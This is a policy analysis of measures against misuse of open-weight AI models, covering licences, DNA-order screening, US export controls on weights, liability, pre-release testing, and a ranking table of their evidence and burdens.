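Many developers publish weights under a licence that bans uses such as fraud or weapons work. The licence gives the developer grounds to sue, or to ask a host to remove an adapted model. It probably influences companies that employ lawyers and have assets to lose.

A licence does little to stop people who are willing to ignore it. The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, built on Meta's Llama 2. Reuters reported on it in November 2024. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to take the model back. Terms of use are more useful for a hosted model. Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 rested partly on Microsoft's terms of use, but the damage to the group came from losing its website.

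### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins. If a sequence matches, a person checks who the customer is and why they want it. Most orders match nothing, so screening places little burden on legitimate biologists. It also works whichever AI model a customer has used, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

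But suppliers vary in how well they screen orders, and many countries don't require screening. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers in a test shipped pieces of the 1918 flu virus that the team had disguised with simple tricks. A buyer can also split an order between suppliers or find one that doesn't screen. AI-designed proteins make evasion easier because they can work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. There is no well-documented case of screening stopping an attack, but attempts are so rare that this is weak evidence about whether screening works.

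### The American rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mainly covered advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of some very large models.

The researcher Lennart Heim explained on a Lawfare podcast that the rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold, and would have been exempt anyway because Meta had published its weights.

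Another exemption covered any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because people have little reason to smuggle a model when they can download a stronger one. This was sensible, but it meant that each stronger open release exempted more closed models. Fine-tuning a published model also remained uncontrolled unless it involved a very large amount of further training.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so there is no evidence about how it would have worked. The rule was meant to keep the strongest models away from rival states. It would hardly have affected criminal chatbots or nudification tools, which run on hosted services or on published models far below the threshold.

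### Why published weights escape

American export law has long exempted most information that anyone can freely obtain. A licence controls a transfer from an exporter to a known recipient, and a public download has no known recipient. After publication, the government would have to control thousands of people who hold copies, many of them abroad.

The Commerce Department also judged in 2025 that open weights did more good than harm at the time. Just Security links the exemption to the intense political backlash against a California bill, SB 1047, and argues that controls on open models would have gaps and would damage innovation and American influence.

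A government could instead require a licence before a developer publishes anything. In the United States, this would raise a free-speech issue. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

Such a law would also bind only developers within the government's reach. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to keep publishing. They give away the weights, sell products and services around them, and benefit when other countries come to depend on their technology. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this strategy to Huawei's in telecoms.

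### Where export controls could still work

Schiffer argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) that these controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning the controls that fail and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that few companies supply and that buyers can't easily replace. Published weights are the opposite, since anyone with a copy can supply them. Three things are closer to the description:

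- **Advanced chips.** Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, and few companies make them. Limits on chips can delay the next open-weight model but do nothing about existing ones. They have not kept Chinese developers from following within months, and the US loosened them in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- **Unpublished weights.** A developer still controls these, so a licence can stop it from sending a copy abroad. It can't stop a thief.
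- **Hosted access.** A provider can cut off customers, but the controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks they were hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

Chips are the strongest candidate, though mainly against states and large developers. A nudification seller needs only a few ordinary ones.

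Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This might happen if, for example, a developer needed a licence to discuss a model's dangerous answers with a foreign biologist who could help fix them.

### Making developers liable for foreseeable misuse

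A government could make a model's developer pay for some of the harm the model causes, instead of controlling where the model goes. Suppose filtering an image model's training data would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm. A developer that pays for none of that harm has no financial reason to filter the data. If courts made the developer pay for harm it could reasonably have prevented, filtering would save it money.

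Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports a general duty of this kind. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, but calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea".

Liability would be hard to apply. The victim of a fraud rarely knows which model wrote the message, and an open-weight model leaves its developer no records to check. Almost any misuse of a capable model is foreseeable, so a loose standard could make a university pay for crimes committed by strangers, and many small developers would stop publishing. Even a large company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against harm on that scale. Limiting liability to developers who skipped a recognised precaution would answer some of these objections, but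 it would first require an agreed list of precautions.

*Responsibility follows control* (2026) would give each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. It would let a government block a release only when product safeguards and rules about use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This approach works well for nudification, where the seller makes the important decisions. It works less well for biological weapons, because someone running a private copy of a model can ignore every later safeguard. The developer's decision to publish is then the last one a government can influence, so the essay's principle supports placing a strict duty on the developer.

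### Requiring tests before open release

Compulsory testing happens before any harm, and it doesn't depend on tracing a crime to a model. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could help cause a catastrophe and to take precautions. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Developers of open models had objected that they would be held responsible for what other people did to their models after release.

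Testing also costs money that small developers may not have, and tests can miss abilities that attackers later draw out. A developer might then cite a passed test as proof that it had done enough. A national requirement would leave foreign models on the same download sites. The cost is easier to justify if testing is required only above some level of ability, since most models could never come close to causing a catastrophe.

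Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act contains fairly little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures to prevent it.

### Ranking the measures

The next table ranks the measures by evidence of effect, strongest first.

| Measure | Evidence of effect | Burden on legitimate users | Need for international cooperation |
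| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure from payment firms | Good for large sites, which changed their rules within weeks. Poor for specialist sellers | High, since lawful adult content goes too | Low, because a few firms handle most card payments |
| Lawsuits against resellers of hosted models | Good for the group that is sued, though others replace it | Very low | Moderate, since members live in many countries |
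| Removal from app stores | Fair. Dozens of apps go each time, and new ones arrive | Low | Low, because two companies run the main stores |
| Removal by model-sharing sites | Fair, but users moved thousands of files elsewhere | Low if the rule covers only real people | Moderate |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | Indirect | Moderate | High |
| DNA-order screening | Tests show large gaps, and successes would be hard to see | Low | High |
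| Liability or compulsory testing | None yet for open weights | Moderate to high, depending on the threshold | High |
| Use-restricting licences | Almost none against criminals | Low | High |
| Export controls on weights | None, since the 2025 rule never took effect | Potentially high | Very high |

Even the strongest evidence is about websites and sellers. None of it shows the result that matters, which is that fewer women found fake nudes of themselves online.

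Evidence is also a poor guide to which measures will prevent rare disasters. DNA screening ranks low in the table, but it is cheap, and a single success could save more lives than all the other measures combined. Governments have a better case for requiring it everywhere than for reviving export controls on model weights. For nudification, the most promising step is for app stores, advertising networks and payment firms to act against the same sellers at the same time, because a seller cut off by only one can usually carry on with the other two.
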